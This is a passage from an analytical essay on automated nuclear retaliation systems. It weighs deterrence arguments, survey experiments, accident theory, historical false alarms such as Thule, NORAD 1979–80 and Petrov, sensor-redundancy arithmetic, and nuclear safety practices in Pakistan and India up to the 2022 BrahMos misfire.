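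A machine triggered only by nuclear explosions would not have responded to Petrov's alarm, because nothing had exploded. This protection against false alarms is the best thing about automated retaliation, but it depends entirely on the trigger. If engineers connected the machine to early-warning satellites instead, it would launch on warning with nobody present to doubt the warning. Perimeter was safer because it required signs of nuclear explosions, a safeguard that would be missing from a machine that followed the looser wording of North Korea's 2022 law.

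A ruler who fears a coup may prefer automated retaliation to pre-delegation, because officers with authority to fire might use it on their own initiative. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" could keep control. But officers can improvise. One who has lost contact with the capital can try another radio, ask a neighbouring base what it has heard, or wait until morning, whereas a machine can do these things only if its designers thought of them.

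Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone will exercise judgement, and Depp and Scharre warn against relying on it. An officer who has trained for years to carry out the procedure may follow it almost mechanically. Still, an officer with pre-delegated authority could refuse to launch, which isn't possible if launch is fully automatic.

A slower alternative to all three is for a state to hide its weapons, name successors to its leaders, and retaliate once the successors have worked out what happened. India's doctrine looks something like this. Nobody has to decide quickly, and false alarms pass before anyone can act on them. But the weapons must survive an attack, and missile submarines or large numbers of mobile launchers are expensive. Automation may appeal to poor states because it looks like a cheap substitute, but it protects only against the loss of command, while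 hidden missiles protect against both kinds of attack.

### Which states would want one?

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the states least sure of their ability to retaliate would be the most willing to accept risky automation. A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one, and they reasoned that states weigh these errors differently. A state that could still retaliate days after an attack can survive missing it at first, so it can treat alarms sceptically. A state that might lose its whole force in half an hour will want its sensors and computers to react sooner, even if that means more false alarms. As an example, the paper cites research on China, whose officials seem to worry more about missing a real attack, whereas American officials worry first about false alarms.

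This argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence to test it because the only well-documented system of this kind is Soviet. The Soviet case partly fits, since Soviet planners did fear decapitation. But the Soviet Union had one of the two largest arsenals in the world, so fear of losing the leadership may matter more than the number of warheads.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz writes that highly vulnerable nuclear powers, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might be more tempted by automation than others, all else being equal. He calls this an empirical question on which evidence should accumulate in the coming years. He also expects autocrats to be more willing to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems, because they distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people involved in a launch.

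The point about autocrats fits North Korea better than Pakistan. Pakistan's army runs the nuclear programme, so it has less reason to build a machine as protection against its own officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (August 2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state might also automate because its conventional forces are weaker and it wants its nuclear threats to make up the difference, or because it expects a fast conventional war to overwhelm it before its leaders can react. Both reasons could apply to Pakistan, which faces a stronger Indian army.

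Horowitz himself gives reasons to doubt that any of these states will automate retaliation. Armed forces want weapons that work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't. They also want full control of their weapons, especially those that can destroy cities. Leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis. He also thinks militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail, which makes full automation of early warning less likely in practice than in theory.

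These points are sensible, but Horowitz's examples of caution come mostly from the United States. He quotes the Pentagon's 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and an American general who in 2016 wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber because of its nuclear role. The United States is very confident that it could retaliate, so on Horowitz's own theory it should be among the countries most reluctant to automate. We therefore can't infer much about North Korea from American reluctance. Pakistan's statement at the United Nations that only humans should decide on nuclear use is more relevant, though Pakistan could break that promise in secret with little consequence.

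If Horowitz is right about temptation, the states most likely to automate would be those that felt unable to wait, whether or not they could build a reliable system. Fear would also lead these states to choose more sensitive settings. Even if new nuclear states were as competent as old ones, the systems that new states switched on might therefore have more false launches.

### The British experiments

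Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. Because there is almost no history to study, they used three survey experiments in Britain, with their predictions registered beforehand.

All participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, people control the Russian weapons as usual. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched it on.

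In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They thought this wording might exaggerate the effect, because a real system could have an override, so they removed it from the later experiments. Each citizen read one version of the story, but there were too few Members of Parliament to divide into groups, so each of them read both versions in random order.

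| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | Support about nine points lower with automation |
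| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

Members of the public fairly consistently thought a Russian nuclear attack was more likely when a machine would launch it. In the first experiment, automation also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but 42 to 47 per cent still supported defying him, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending, but they found no significant effect on either. In their August article, they put the gain in credibility among the public at over 13 points. That figure may come from the second experiment, since the article mentions more than 1,000 citizens.

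The MPs' responses are harder to interpret because they were less willing to defy an automated threat, yet found it no more believable than an ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that an unprecedented computer threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Either could be true, but they proposed both explanations after seeing the result. With 117 participants and a modest effect, the result could also be due to chance.

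The larger problem with applying this evidence to small arsenals is the scenario. British readers had good reason to take the story seriously because Russia is a large nuclear power with a history of making nuclear threats and of building a semi-automatic system. The threat in the story was also meant to support an invasion. A state that automates because it fears for its leaders' lives wants to deter an attack on itself, and ordinary nuclear threats are already most credible in that situation. The fictional machine also responded to a conventional attack on troops abroad, before any nuclear explosion, which makes it very different from one that retaliates after the government is dead.

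The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether automation would stabilise a small arsenal, and the part that does apply is not reassuring. Schwartz and Horowitz liken the Russian plan to Pakistan's in the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and sceptics regard the war as a failure of nuclear blackmail. If automation makes nuclear threats more frightening, such a gamble might look more promising, and a government could use a system built for protection to shield an offensive.

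### Secret machines and empty threats

A doomsday machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, as the title character of Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film Dr Strangelove points out. But convincing the enemy is harder than the film implies, because a government would have to prove that its software will launch the missiles. It is very unlikely to show anyone the code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses.

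Writers on nuclear bargaining often compare a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state with an automated system it can't demonstrate to a driver who has torn out the wheel but can't get it through the window, and who therefore can't swerve but has gained nothing by it.

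A state could also claim to have an automated retaliation system that it hasn't built. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in their August article that governments would have an incentive to bluff, and they think an enemy might respond to even a moderate probability that the claim was true. They expect such claims to be more believable from autocrats who are known to distrust their armies. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation may already be such a bluff. If so, North Korea gets much of the available deterrence without the risk of a machine misreading a sensor.

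To frighten an enemy with automated retaliation, a government has to publicize the system but may not have to build it. Reassuring its own leaders requires a system they believe in, which can stay secret. The Soviet Union built one in secret, and a bluff wouldn't have calmed Soviet leaders because they would have known it was one. For a government that wants to deter its enemies and isn't especially worried about reassuring its own leaders, bluffing is cheaper and much safer, at least until the bluff is discovered.

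### Waltz's premises and the machine

Waltz believed that a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If he was right, raising that chance from 20 to 62 per cent, as in the example above, hardly matters, because a leader who won't accept a 20 per cent risk of losing a capital city is already deterred. Automation would then add almost nothing to deterrence while creating a risk that the machine fires by mistake.

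As a rough calculation, suppose the chance of a deliberate first strike is one in a thousand each year, and the machine would halve it. The machine would then prevent one attack every two thousand years on average, so it must launch by mistake less often than that to do more good than harm. This standard becomes stricter the better deterrence already works, so anyone who shares Waltz's confidence in deterrence should require the machine to be extremely reliable.

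The standard is easier to meet if the machine replaces launch on warning. If that policy would cause one mistaken launch in five hundred years, removing that risk is a benefit of the machine, which would then break even if it caused one mistaken launch in four hundred years. Nobody knows the real figures for any country, but the case for automation is strongest where the existing arrangements are worst. A state could also abandon launch on warning without building the machine.

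Automation is not much help in the rare crisis when ordinary caution fails, which is where an optimist might say extra deterrence matters. Knopf's leader who strikes first to lose six cities instead of twelve is in such a crisis. In the example with ten missiles, a first strike would destroy nine of them on average, with or without the machine, and an attacker who expects to be hit anyway would rather face one missile than ten. The machine makes killing the leaders less useful and may encourage the enemy to concentrate on the missiles.

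Automation also conflicts with Waltz's reason for expecting peace. He relied on leaders to consider the consequences and hold back, as he thought Amin and Gaddafi had done. Automated threats are supposed to be credible because a machine can't do that. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Programmers could program the machine to take account of consequences, but then the enemy could again hope that it wouldn't fire.

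Automated retaliation can be consistent with deterrence, because deterrence has to influence the attacker, who can still weigh the consequences. A careful leader on the other side might have good reasons to decide in advance to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. But events may not match the case the leader had in mind. A single explosion might be an accident or the work of a third country, or a limited strike might leave room to negotiate. A leader who was still alive and able to communicate would want to find out before risking what was left of the country. An automated system would instead carry out a decision made earlier by someone who didn't know what had happened.

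Automated retaliation is more dangerous if both sides adopt it. Suppose India and Pakistan each had a machine that launched after a nuclear explosion on its own territory and a loss of contact with its leaders. If one country mistakenly launched a strike that destroyed the other's capital, the other's machine would retaliate, and that retaliation could trigger the first country's machine. Waltz's mechanism needs somebody who can stop between those steps, because a commitment to retaliate automatically deters only an opponent who can still choose not to launch.

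Perhaps leaders as careful as Waltz described would never turn on an automated retaliation system. Horowitz's point about leaders' dislike of losing control suggests this, and it is consistent with the lack of evidence that any small nuclear power has built one. If so, optimism about new nuclear states doesn't support automated retaliation. That optimism implies that sensible governments will avoid automated retaliation, and that any government that adopts it is already too frightened to be reassured by the ordinary restraints.

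A system like Perimeter avoids part of this objection because people still make the final decision. But Waltz's argument was about rulers who want a country left to rule. Officers in a sealed bunker may see much less reason to hold back when a machine has just signaled that their government is gone.

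## How can an automated launch system fail even when its parts work?

An automated launch system can fail because parts that each do their job combine in a way nobody planned for. For example, the Mars Polar Lander, an American space probe, crashed in 1999, and investigators blamed stray signals that its landing legs gave off as they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software, working as programmed, took the signals to mean the probe had landed and shut off the engines in mid-air. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the crash to show that an accident can happen without any part breaking.

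A system designed to retaliate after a country's leaders are killed has a similar weakness. It has to rely on indirect signs of their deaths, such as a violent shock and a silent telephone line, which other events can also produce.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A university has only the first feature, so it usually has time to correct an unexpected mistake. A dam has only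 the second, because it can fail very fast but in ways that engineers understand fairly well.

An incident during the Cuban missile crisis illustrates both features. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off an alarm. The figure was a bear, but at an air base in neighbouring Wisconsin the alarm wrongly signalled that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their fighters. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Nobody had intended a fence alarm in one state to send pilots to their fighters in another (complexity), and there were only minutes to notice the mistake (coupling).

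Automation tends to tighten the coupling between steps. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it can remove the slack between one action and the next and speed everything up to machine pace. In a chain of people, much of that slack consists of telephone calls and hesitation, which seem inefficient but are useful when something goes wrong.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system of this kind if an accident could be catastrophic. By that standard no country should have an automated launch system, however competent its armed forces.

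### The high reliability reply

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too gloomy. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, including two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and teams of firefighters. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations at sea as the activity closest to the "edge of the envelope", because crews had to work safely and quickly in the least stable surroundings.

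High reliability theory grew out of this work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises the theory's advice. An organisation should have several independent channels for communicating and making decisions, and should let the people nearest a danger respond to it. It should also recruit people who care about safety, train them constantly and study its near misses.

Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep wide gaps between aircraft so that they have time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop a landing, though not approve one, and a mistaken stop usually means only that the pilot has to make a second approach. Combat is different, and Dulac and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner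 in 1988, as evidence that war strains even reliable crews.

This objection matters a great deal for automated retaliation. A government would switch the system on only in a crisis or a war, so a good peacetime record would be weak evidence of how it would behave then. The one-way authority on the carrier deck is still worth copying because it lets many people stop a dangerous act without letting any of them start one.

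### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear operations. As in his work on new nuclear states, he treated the American forces as a hard case. The Strategic Air Command was well funded and trained constantly, and it had no accidental war or accidental nuclear explosion, as high reliability theory would predict.

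But Sagan found many close calls in declassified archives and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better. He thought common sense, restraint by outsiders and luck had prevented disaster at least as much as the official safeguards had. He also thought the organisations learned badly from their errors, because officials preferred to blame a cheap component or a careless individual.

People who trust the safeguards can fairly reply that someone caught the error every time. The details of each incident therefore matter, because an automated system would be as safe as the American and Soviet ones only if it kept whatever stopped the error.

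### The Thule crash, 1968

In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber circling near Thule in Greenland, where a large radar scanned for Soviet missiles. The bomber was there to prevent a false alarm. If the base went silent, the crew could look down and report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had broken down.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of one of these bombers. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

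Sagan asked what commanders in the United States would have seen if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close to the base. The radar would have stopped transmitting, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, and nuclear detonation detectors would have registered the explosion. Every instrument would have worked correctly, but their combined readings would have indicated a Soviet attack that had not happened.

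The main protection was the design of the bombs, which made a nuclear explosion unlikely if the conventional explosives went off unevenly. The base also survived and could report what had happened. Neither protection was part of the warning system, whose own backup had brought the hazard to Thule. An automated retaliation system with the same kinds of sensor could not have distinguished the accident Sagan imagined from an attack.

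### The training data, November 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, warning screens at the Pentagon, the Strategic Air Command and NORAD (the US-Canadian command that collects missile warnings) showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The data came from software that simulated one.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that version a distortion. NORAD was testing the software on its own computers when the simulated attack somehow reached the live display, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault exactly.

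Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Robert Gates, who worked for the National Security Council and later ran the CIA, recalled that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 250 missiles were incoming, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had shown no launches. A later release from the National Security Archive gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

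The independent check was the raw data from the satellites and radars, which the simulation could not affect because it had entered the system after the sensors. A launch machine connected only to NORAD's processed output would have received what looked like a real attack, because the software was designed to simulate one realistically. The Pentagon afterwards moved NORAD's testing to a separate computer system, an example of loosening a coupling.

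### The faulty chip, June 1980

Hart and Goldwater investigated the next alarms for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

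A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but an airborne command post in the Pacific took off anyway because the alert procedure was already under way.

The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all the main command posts as well as to NORAD. NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to the other command posts. Engineers later gave it a display that showed this and changed the test message so that it no longer contained missile counts.

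The fault recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to look for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Technicians had already installed a program to catch a repeat, but according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), the program did not immediately identify the error.

GAO, Congress's auditor, found larger problems than the 46-cent chip. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* criticised poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In testimony to Congress, GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures for the false warnings.

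Hart and Goldwater judged that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines. But they also worried about whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a stretch of bad data. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thought that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The senators were right about what happened that night, but Sagan's point matters more for a machine that would operate mainly in crises.

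The Senate report also shows how often the officers had to use their judgement. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, or roughly 98 a year. At that rate, a machine that wrongly accepted one in a thousand detections as an attack would make a grave mistake about once a decade. A small state watching one neighbour would probably see fewer ambiguous events, but it would still need a very low error rate.

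### The sunlit clouds, September 1983

The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983 began when sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like the exhaust of rising missiles. The satellite's sensor correctly detected the bright spots, and the computer applied its rule for recognising a launch.

Petrov recalled that the system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. A siren sounded and a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a system could display what it has measured, in this case a "flash", and leave a person to interpret it. This would take longer but would reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

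The error went no further than Petrov, who doubted the warning and had no confirmation from ground radar. Radar was a valuable check because it detects solid objects, so sunlight on a cloud would not cause the same error. But it can detect a distant missile only after the missile has climbed above the horizon. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) notes that some newer missiles could arrive in as little as five minutes. A state with a hostile neighbour may have to choose between waiting for radar confirmation and launching in time.

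### Two checks with one cause

The errors in 1979 and 1983 did not lead to a launch because a second source of information did not share the fault of the first. Whether two sensors give an automated system the same protection depends on what could make both go wrong at once.

Suppose a small state builds a machine that launches its missiles if seismic sensors around the capital register a shock as strong as a nuclear explosion and all links to the leaders' bunker are dead for ten minutes. The engineers estimate that, on any day of a crisis, a false shock reading has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, and so does a failure of the links for some ordinary reason. They multiply the two chances and tell the government that both errors will occur together only once in 10,000 such days.

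Suppose there is then an earthquake. The sensors correctly register a strong shock, which also breaks cables, topples radio masts and cuts power to the telephone exchange, so the communication links fail. The machine correctly applies its rule and treats the leaders as dead, although they are alive and only unable to communicate.

A conventional air raid could have the same effect, and a raid is more likely while the system is on, since the government would have switched it on because of a war. The enemy might hit an ammunition store, causing a blast like the one at Basra in 1991, and bomb the telephone exchanges the same night.

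The mistake is to multiply the two chances as if the errors were independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of both errors is the chance of a false shock reading multiplied by the chance that the links fail *given that there has been such a reading*. If an earthquake or a bomb can cause both, this second chance is higher than 1 in 100.

| Chance that the links fail, given a false shock reading | Chance of both on one day | Chance of both at least once in a 30-day crisis |
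|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 14 per cent |
| Certain | 1 in 100 | 26 per cent |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. In every row, a false shock reading and a dead link each occur on one day in a hundred, as the engineers had promised. An inspector would therefore find the danger only by examining the sensors and the links together.

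Experienced engineers have made this mistake too. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts how a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. A shared design can be as dangerous as a shared environment. When the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down during its first flight in 1996, control passed to an identical backup, which made the same error and shut down too.

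The small state could add a radiation detector, as the Soviet designers of Perimeter reportedly did. An earthquake doesn't normally release radiation, so the detector would deal with the example above. But it wouldn't help if one of the state's own warheads exploded by accident near the capital. As in Sagan's version of Thule, all the sensor readings would be correct even though there had been no attack.

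### When backups add danger

Engineers call the use of spare parts and duplicate checks redundancy. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) says that a backup generally makes a system less likely to fail, but by less than managers assume, because failures are rarely independent. Sagan goes further and argues that a backup can make things worse, with Thule as his best example.

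Sagan returned to the subject after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that extra guards could increase the danger. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. The paper reports that a computer simulation of adding guards to a site supported two of them.

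In an automated launch system, a common-mode error could let one fault defeat several safeguards, perhaps because a new sensor feeds the same computer as the old ones. Social shirking could occur if each duty officer assumes that someone else will catch a mistake. A government could overcompensate by trusting its backups so much that it sets a more sensitive trigger or leaves the machine on for longer. Dulac and colleagues say NASA's managers did something similar in 1986, when they launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because they were relying on a backup seal.

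Downer illustrates how a spare can do harm with the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of losing all power.

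An extra launch sensor can do the same kind of harm, depending on how engineers connect it. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 1 time in 100 and misses a real attack 1 time in 10, and that their errors are independent. If either of two sensors can trigger a launch, the system misses only 1 real attack in 100, but its false alarms nearly double, to about 2 in 100. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000, but the system misses 19 attacks in 100. This trade-off is the always/never dilemma, and a government that mainly fears a disarming strike will be tempted to let either sensor trigger the launch.

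The pitfalls of redundancy matter more in a launch system than in most machines, because an unintended launch and a failure to launch when required can both be catastrophic. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) complained that an earlier article in the journal Risk Analysis had overemphasised these pitfalls. Yellman is probably right about most machines, where a spare that cuts in needlessly does little damage.

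### What would loosen the coupling?

Perrow considered redundancy the only engineering remedy for accidents, and Dulac and colleagues think this is why he was so pessimistic. They prefer to simplify the design and loosen the coupling between its parts. For an automated launch system, this could mean adding delays, giving people a veto and using truly separate sensors. Each of these measures has drawbacks, which are greatest for a state that expects a fast attack.

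A delay like Perimeter's gives people time to repair a cable or drive to the bunker. If half of all accidental breaks in communication end within an hour, waiting an hour halves the number of mistaken launches that depend on them. But the state may lose missiles while it waits, and how many it loses depends on how well they are hidden. Suppose four missiles survive a first strike and the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of them in any hour. The state can expect to have about three left after one hour and about one after six. A state with mobile launchers can therefore tolerate a short delay. A state that expects to lose everything in the first salvo can't wait even five minutes, so it would have to launch on warning and accept the false alarms.

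A human veto works only if the person holding it has information that the machine doesn't. The American officers in 1980 could look at the sensor data themselves, but an officer in a bunker who sees only a lamp marked "attack confirmed" has little reason to object.

The veto also has to reach the machine, so the designers must decide what the machine does when it receives no signal. If it launches unless someone forbids it, a broken cable blocks the veto just when the leaders need it. If it launches only if someone consents, an enemy can disable it by killing whoever gives consent. Perimeter reportedly needed its officers' consent. A small state could copy this arrangement, but it would have to build a protected bunker and trust the officers in it, so a ruler who wanted the machine because he distrusted his officers would gain very little.

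Separate sensors should measure different things in different places, and the system can require a majority of them to agree. If their errors are independent, three sensors like those in the earlier calculation, any two of which must agree, produce false alarms about 3 times in 10,000 and miss about 3 attacks in 100. Both rates are much lower than for a single sensor. However, the state has to pay for and maintain a third network. If all three networks surround the same capital, an earthquake or a week of bombing could still trip two of them and cause a false alarm, even if the third works correctly.

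## Are safety practices weaker in newer nuclear states?

Any automated launch system depends on people to align the sensors, check the cables, replace worn parts and report mistakes. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do these jobs worse than the United States or the Soviet Union had. Armed forces in some of these states have made elementary mistakes and been slow to admit them. But the United States made a mistake at least as bad in 2007, involving nuclear warheads. Too little information is public to rank countries by how safely they handle their weapons.

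### Sagan's evidence

In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan's main evidence that newcomers build cruder weapons is an Iraqi bomb design that United Nations inspectors examined after the 1991 Gulf War. The design packed so much uranium into the core that the inspectors thought the bomb would be close to exploding while it sat on a workbench. One of them said a rifle bullet could set it off. Iraq never finished a bomb, so we don't know whether its engineers would have corrected this. South African engineers examined their country's first device and decided it fell short of their safety standards. Sagan sees this as a sign of danger, but it also shows that engineers in a small, secret programme could recognise an unsafe bomb.

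Sagan gives several examples of safety risks during political instability. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile fired 800 kilometres across China with a live nuclear warhead, because he thought the weapons programme needed a public success to protect it from radicals. In 1961, France rushed a nuclear test in Algeria to keep rebellious troops from getting hold of the device. In 1991, Soviet forces hurriedly moved warheads out of unstable regions. In 1992, a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the safety systems. Investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

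None of these examples comes from a new nuclear state in the sense used here. Lithuania had no nuclear weapons of its own, and China, France and the Soviet Union were all among the first five nuclear powers. China and France were still new to nuclear weapons at the time, but the Soviet Union had had them for 42 years. The examples do support the claim that upheaval makes people take risks with dangerous technology, which is a reason to worry about an unstable country however long it has had the bomb.

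### South Asia in 2001

Sagan offered more direct evidence in his 2001 article on India and Pakistan. In January of that year, India's defence secretary visited a factory in Hyderabad that made the Milan, a missile with a range of two kilometres. Nobody had disconnected the electrical circuits of the missile on display, and the plant manager accidentally touched the start button. The missile struck and killed the programme's quality control officer, then injured five other workers when it hit the ground. The Milan is not a nuclear weapon, and one factory accident is weak evidence about the safety of warheads. But the accident happened during a visit by the head of the ministry, when the staff had a very strong reason to be careful.

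Two Pakistani incidents are closer to the problem of automated launch. In May 1998, shortly before Pakistan's nuclear tests, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. No attack came, and the officers may have misidentified a stray F-16 or an Israeli cargo plane carrying armoured cars for Benjamin Netanyahu. Or they may have invented or exaggerated the threat to push Sharif into testing. Ten years earlier, a huge explosion at an ammunition dump near Rawalpindi made some Pakistani decision-makers fear that an Indian attack had begun. Sagan thought the cause was probably a rocket that exploded accidentally during loading, though others suspected sabotage.

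Sagan also found almost no independent oversight of the people in charge. Pakistan had no independent body to question its military planners and weapons scientists. India had a nuclear regulator, but according to Sagan its chairman lost his job after identifying safety problems at power reactors. At the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which works on nuclear weapons, the director appointed the board that was supposed to monitor him. The weakness persisted on the civilian side, where India's national auditor complained in 2012 that the regulator was still legally subordinate to the government.

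Neither country had a personnel reliability programme in 2001. Such programmes screen and monitor people who work with nuclear weapons for mental illness, drug use and other signs that they may be unsafe. The American programme removed between 2.5 and 5 per cent of previously approved staff each year. If Pakistan had a thousand people in sensitive posts and the American rate applied there, 25 to 50 of them would have become unsuitable each year, and Pakistan had no such programme to identify them.

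### What Pakistan and India have built since

Pakistan has since created the institutions that Sagan found missing, at least formally. The Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation led by a general, manages the arsenal for the National Command Authority and has its own security force, which Pakistani officials say has more than 20,000 people. The division checks the health, finances, politics and religious views of staff before they start sensitive work and again later. Officials also say that two or three people must act together at critical steps, and that coded locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation.

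Outsiders can confirm that the division exists, that it is large and that its officers talk about nuclear safety in the same terms as American specialists, but they can't inspect the locks or confirm how well the screening works. *The New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons, including on night-vision goggles and training. But Pakistan didn't let the Americans into its nuclear sites, so they couldn't see how it used the equipment and training. In 2001, Sagan had wanted such help limited to storage and transport because he worried that better safety devices might persuade Pakistan that it could safely put warheads on missiles.

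Most of the independent evidence about Pakistani security comes from sites without nuclear weapons. Militants fought their way into the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi in 2009 and a naval air base in Karachi in 2011. Those attacks are a reason not to take official assurances on trust, but bases that hold warheads may be much better guarded. Protection against thieves and militants also does little to prevent the kind of accident that matters most for an automated system, such as one caused by a sensor facing the wrong way.

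Less is known about India's safety practices. Civilian scientists have traditionally kept custody of the warheads, and since 2003 a Strategic Forces Command has managed the nuclear forces. Indian officials have published much less than Pakistani ones about screening and coded locks, possibly because foreign governments have worried less about Indian weapons being stolen. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether India's practices are good or bad. The best evidence comes from accidents with conventional weapons, which the air force has had to explain.

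### India's missile in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile without a warhead took off from an air force base near Sirsa in northern India. It flew for about seven minutes and hit the boundary wall of a small house in the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, according to The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'*. Nobody died. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India acknowledged it a day after that, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

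In August 2022, Janes (2022) reported that the air force's court of inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed all three, and details emerged later because one of them sued. The launcher was due to travel in a road convoy as part of an inspection. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the convoy commander had not made sure that crews unplugged the "combat connectors", the cables linking the loaded missiles to their launcher. The air force also argued that the combat crew knew the missiles were still connected and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing one.

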